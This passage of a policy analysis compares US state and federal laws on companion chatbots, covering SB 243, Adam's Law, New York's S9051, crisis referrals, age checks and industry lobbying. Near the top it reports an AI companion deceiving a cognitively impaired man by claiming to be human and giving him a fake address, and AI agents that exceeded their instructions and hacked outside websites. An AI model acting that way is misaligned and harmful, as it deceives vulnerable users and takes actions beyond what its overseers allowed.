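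The study may also be too narrow. Its questions focus on children and teenagers, and in February 2026 Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) pressed the agency to look at older adults too. They described a man whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

The FTC has since opened an AI investigation separate from the one into companion chatbots. The agency confirmed it in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), after companies had disclosed that AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes subpoenas from this newer investigation. Anthropic did not receive one of the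 companion chatbot orders.

### California's annual reports

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires every operator to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The statute requires the office to post data from the reports on its website, although Daily Journal says the operators must do this. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, Adam's Law changes the section of SB 243 on operators' main duties, but not the sections on reports and private lawsuits.

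The referral counts will be difficult to interpret. If two companies each report 10,000 referrals, one may have ten times as many users as the other, or a detector that misses most suicidal messages, or one that flags song lyrics. Regulators won't be able to tell which from the reports. The reports may include "only" the items on the statute's list, so an operator can't add its number of users or what happened after a referral. SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" but does not name any or require operators to report the results.

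According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have required regular audits by independent third parties. The enacted law does not, so nobody outside the company routinely checks the counts. The reports will still have some value because they will be public and will cover small operators that the FTC never contacted. A company whose referrals suddenly fell by 90% would also face questions about the drop.

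Utah could collect more informative documents. A policy that meets the statute's requirements would describe how the supplier tests its chatbot and handles emergencies, and the state's licensing division treats policy filings as public records, with some exceptions. But filing is voluntary, and suppliers with weak safety practices have the least reason to file. New York's Article 47 requires no reports, so the state's attorney general has to rely on complaints, the press and investigations.

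### The enforcement record

No official action under New York's Article 47 or Utah's HB 452 was publicly known by early December 2026. States have sued chatbot companies under other laws. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Utah, announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these lawsuits to earlier claims against Meta.

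A private lawsuit may be an early test of SB 243. A Bay Area mother is suing Google and the developer of PolyBuzz, a role-play app, alleging that her nine-year-old daughter could access sexually explicit role-play without an age check. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reports that she seeks damages for emotional distress and invokes "California's new chatbot law". That is probably SB 243, because a California law signed in September does not normally take effect until the following January.

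If so, the missing age check would still not itself violate SB 243 as signed. The law's limits on sexual content would help her only if the operator knew the girl was a minor and the role-play included sexual images or directly encouraged sexual conduct. Google would be liable under SB 243 only if it counted as an operator of the platform. She may have a simpler claim if the app never warned that companion chatbots might be unsuitable for some minors, but she would still have to show that the missing warning caused the harm.

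## What later laws took from SB 243 and what they rejected

By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and the other ten followed in 2026. It would be easy to assume that the ten copied SB 243, but legislators who have read about the same deaths will often think of the same rules. It is reasonable to call SB 243 the template for another law if:

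- the other law came later;
- it shares wording that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently;
- its sponsors or an official analysis cite SB 243.

### Washington, Oregon and Hawaii

All ten laws came after SB 243. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, a comparison by three DLA Piper lawyers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), found that most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain relationships across multiple interactions, which is close to SB 243's definition. Five states use broader language, so Washington, Oregon, Hawaii, Georgia and Rhode Island are the most likely to have borrowed its wording.

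All twelve laws require a crisis protocol, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. SB 243 and New York's older law, Article 47, both work this way, so the similarity doesn't show which state the others followed. Reporting requirements are better evidence, because SB 243 requires companies to report crisis referrals to state authorities and Article 47 does not. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of bills from early 2026 that typically included this requirement.

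The most distinctive match is in Hawaii's SB 3001, which requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, the same phrase that SB 243 uses in section 22603(d). Tobey and colleagues overlook this when they describe Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's with even an indirect reference to clinical practices.

Oregon's SB 1546 goes further than SB 243 when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis referral. The company must then use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes, while a California operator could just show the hotline number again. Washington's HB 2225 requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. SB 243 requires only a notice that the chatbot is not human, which companies don't have to show to every adult.

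SB 243 probably influenced all three of these laws, but we found no sponsor or official analysis that names it as the source of any of them. Some of its ideas may have reached Hawaii through Oregon, since Transformer compares the other states' bills, including Hawaii's, with Oregon's law rather than California's.

### Broader laws in other states

The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business tools and other narrow uses. The maker of a general assistant can't avoid these laws by arguing that its product doesn't meet social needs.

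Most of the laws protect minors when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, which is broader than SB 243's original requirement of actual knowledge. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, though Georgia requires this only when it is proportionate to the risk of users reaching sexually explicit features.

Many of these laws also limit techniques that keep minors talking, such as points and rewards, or require parental controls. SB 243 as signed did not include either requirement.

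Connecticut's law departs the most from SB 243. According to Tobey and colleagues, the law forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company can therefore break the law by offering a dangerous product, even if it took reasonable measures to make it safe. California's legislature passed a bill with much the same design in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

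### Google's part in the state bills

Transformer examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in March 2026. They closely resembled Oregon's law, but with changes that favored companies:

- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded popular products from Google and Meta.
- They limited lawsuits by injured users, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general.
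- They narrowly defined when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Arizona's bill, for example, protected only minors who held an account.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The shared wording doesn't prove that Google wrote the exemptions, but it suggests coordination, as does McQue's reporting on the industry's efforts to win them.

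Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, had not seen any model bill but said that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". He also objected to one of the supposed favors, Hawaii's wording on minors, because he thought it could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data.

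Five of those six states had chatbot laws by September, although Nebraska's came through a different bill. Google may not have gotten everything it wanted. Hawaii's enacted law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses, so its legislators may have removed the March draft's exemption.

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google asks Congress for some rules that SB 243 lacks, including a ban on "gamified rewards" for minors and disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient.

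### What California removed from SB 243

California's legislators had also considered restricting rewards. The version of SB 243 that the Legislature analyzed in April 2025 required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. Unpredictable rewards make slot machines hard to leave. By July, the Legislature was giving the example of a companion that messages an inactive user to say "I miss you".

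The same drafts would have required outside audits and made operators notify every user that the chatbot was AI, at the start of each interaction and every three hours. Operators would also have had to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide with users. That figure would have been more useful than the count of crisis referrals that the final law requires, because it measures the chatbot's behavior rather than users' distress.

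TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that audits and notices would burden general-purpose models that posed less risk. It also feared lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice. In a later letter, which the California Legislature quotes, TechNet said that legislators had removed the audits after the industry explained their costs. Legislators kept the three-hour notice only for users known to be minors.

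### Newsom's veto of AB 1064

In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but warned that the bill might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on companion chatbots for minors. He promised to build on SB 243 with another bill the following year.

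His worry had some basis, because a persistent user can get a language model to say many things its developer tried to prevent. A cautious company might conclude that no chatbot was safe to offer a 16-year-old. But the word "foreseeably" might have protected companies from liability for bizarre failures, and supporters intended the bill to keep a product away from children until its maker could control it.

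AB 1064's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to the measure's content and to the process, and one of them, Children Now, said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the effort. Padilla's second chatbot bill, SB 1119, built on the measure's framework.

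### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The name presumably refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods.

Adam's Law is the only later law that clearly meets all three conditions for treating SB 243 as a template. It has the same author, it uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot by reference, and its official analysis discusses SB 243 at length. It also keeps SB 243's crisis protocol and its AI notice for users who might otherwise be misled.

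The signed text of SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors (GovBuddy, 2026). Under the new law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an app will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. When that signal can't establish a user's age, such as when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, the operator will have to meet a standard from California's social media law. The draft regulations for that law allow face-based age estimates and identity documents, but not a user's own statement of age.

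An operator that admits children will have to:

- limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings;
- turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations by default;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
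- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reduce them;
- notify a linked parent, or connect the child directly to a crisis line, if it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.

The time limits are much stricter than SB 243's reminders. If a teenager talks to a companion for 40 minutes at a time, the default limits would stop her after her third conversation of the day.

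The bill also brings back audits, but phases them in. Existing chatbots need one by 1 January 2029 and then every two years. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many small companion apps. Legislators softened this bill too. The July 2026 version that the California Legislature analyzed would have required annual audits and allowed punitive damages.

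### Narrower lawsuits, larger penalties

SB 243 had no civil penalties. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left the time limits off for 1,000 children, and a court counted one violation per child, the operator could owe up to $5 million even if nobody could prove an injury.

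Adam's Law gives families a weaker right to sue than SB 243 does. A child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue only over actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The law has no equivalent of SB 243's $1,000 minimum award. Families can sue over some unlawful advertising during a chat, but only a prosecutor can enforce the law's rules on selling data, such as a child's conversations. SB 243's own right to sue remains, but only for the duties that Adam's Law leaves in place.

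### The gap in early 2027

Adam's Law sets no later date for deleting SB 243's duties towards minors, so they end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacements don't start until 1 July, so for six months California will have neither the old duties nor most of the new ones.

| Duty | Until 31 December 2026 | January to June 2027 | From 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | All users | All users | All users, with more for children |
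| AI notice to minors who would not be misled | Known minors | None | Children |
| Break reminders | Known minors | None | Usage reminders and time limits for children |
| Limits on sexual content | Known minors | None | Children |
| Determine age or protect everyone as a child | None | In force | In force |

The age rule will require many operators to find out which users are children six months before the new protections for those children take effect. An operator can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protections, but those don't take effect until July.

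The gap was probably an accident. In July 2026, TechNet complained that operators would face two standards for notices to minors and for sexual content, because the bill then left SB 243's rules in force. The committee's analysis suggested aligning the two laws. Legislators did so by deleting the old rules, apparently without matching the dates.

The gap may have little practical effect, because a company that already sends reminders has little reason to stop for six months, and California's other laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material still apply. But a company that did stop would not violate either chatbot law. The legislature could close the gap with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote. That margin may well be achievable, since the Senate approved the final version of Adam's Law 39-0.

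### New York's S9051

New York enacted a second chatbot law, S9051. It takes effect on the same day as the deletion in California, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) warns that an approval memo could change the date.

New York's definition begins by describing a generative AI system "with a natural language interface" that gives "adaptive responses to user inputs". SB 243 uses nearly the same words but also requires the responses to be human-like and the system to be capable of meeting social needs. New York leaves out both conditions, so a general assistant would probably fall under its definition, though no court has decided this.

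The New York bill draws more on AB 1064 than on SB 243. The California Legislature describes it as building on AB 1064's language, and the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* credits Common Sense Media, AB 1064's sponsor, with helping to develop it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes New York's Business Council repeating Newsom's objection, warning that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. Governor Hochul signed the bill despite that objection.

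Like SB 243, S9051 defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows is under 18. But S9051 lets an operator offer the features it prohibits for minors only to users whose age it has checked, which removes the incentive SB 243 gives operators not to find out a user's age.

Some of New York's restrictions are stricter than California's new ones. Adam's Law lets a parent turn a companion chatbot's memory back on, while New York bars chatbots from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. California targets praise that is excessive for the context, while New York prohibits flattery altogether. Telling a child that her essay is excellent might be flattery or fair feedback. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior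 begins".

The January version of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) would have barred a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" when talking to a minor. It would also have let injured people sue for punitive damages and required courts to presume that a chatbot contributed to self-harm it had encouraged. Legislators dropped all three provisions before passing the bill. Only the attorney general can enforce the final law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

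### Congress and state law

The GUARD Act most likely arose separately from SB 243 and borrowed a little of its wording. Its original definition shared a phrase with SB 243 that was already in California's March 2025 draft, so Hawley's staff could have found it months before Newsom signed the law. But the GUARD Act's main idea, a ban for minors, is the result Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

SB 243's crisis protocol would probably remain in force, because the bill would preserve state laws that are at least as protective. Adam's Law would lose much of its purpose for role-play companions, because minors could no longer use them legally. It would still matter for general assistants that meet California's definition of a companion but not the federal one.

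The CHATBOT Act, a competing Senate bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, is closer to Adam's Law. It would require "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls the bill an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, which have defeated many state laws on children's online safety.

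Broader preemption is a greater threat to the states. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law to override state AI laws that conflict with his policy, but exempted state child safety protections. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media called a weak federal law that preempts the states "a nonstarter".

An exception for child safety would probably protect Adam's Law and S9051, but it might not protect the rules for adults in SB 243 and New York's Article 47, such as the AI notice and crisis referrals for suicidal users.
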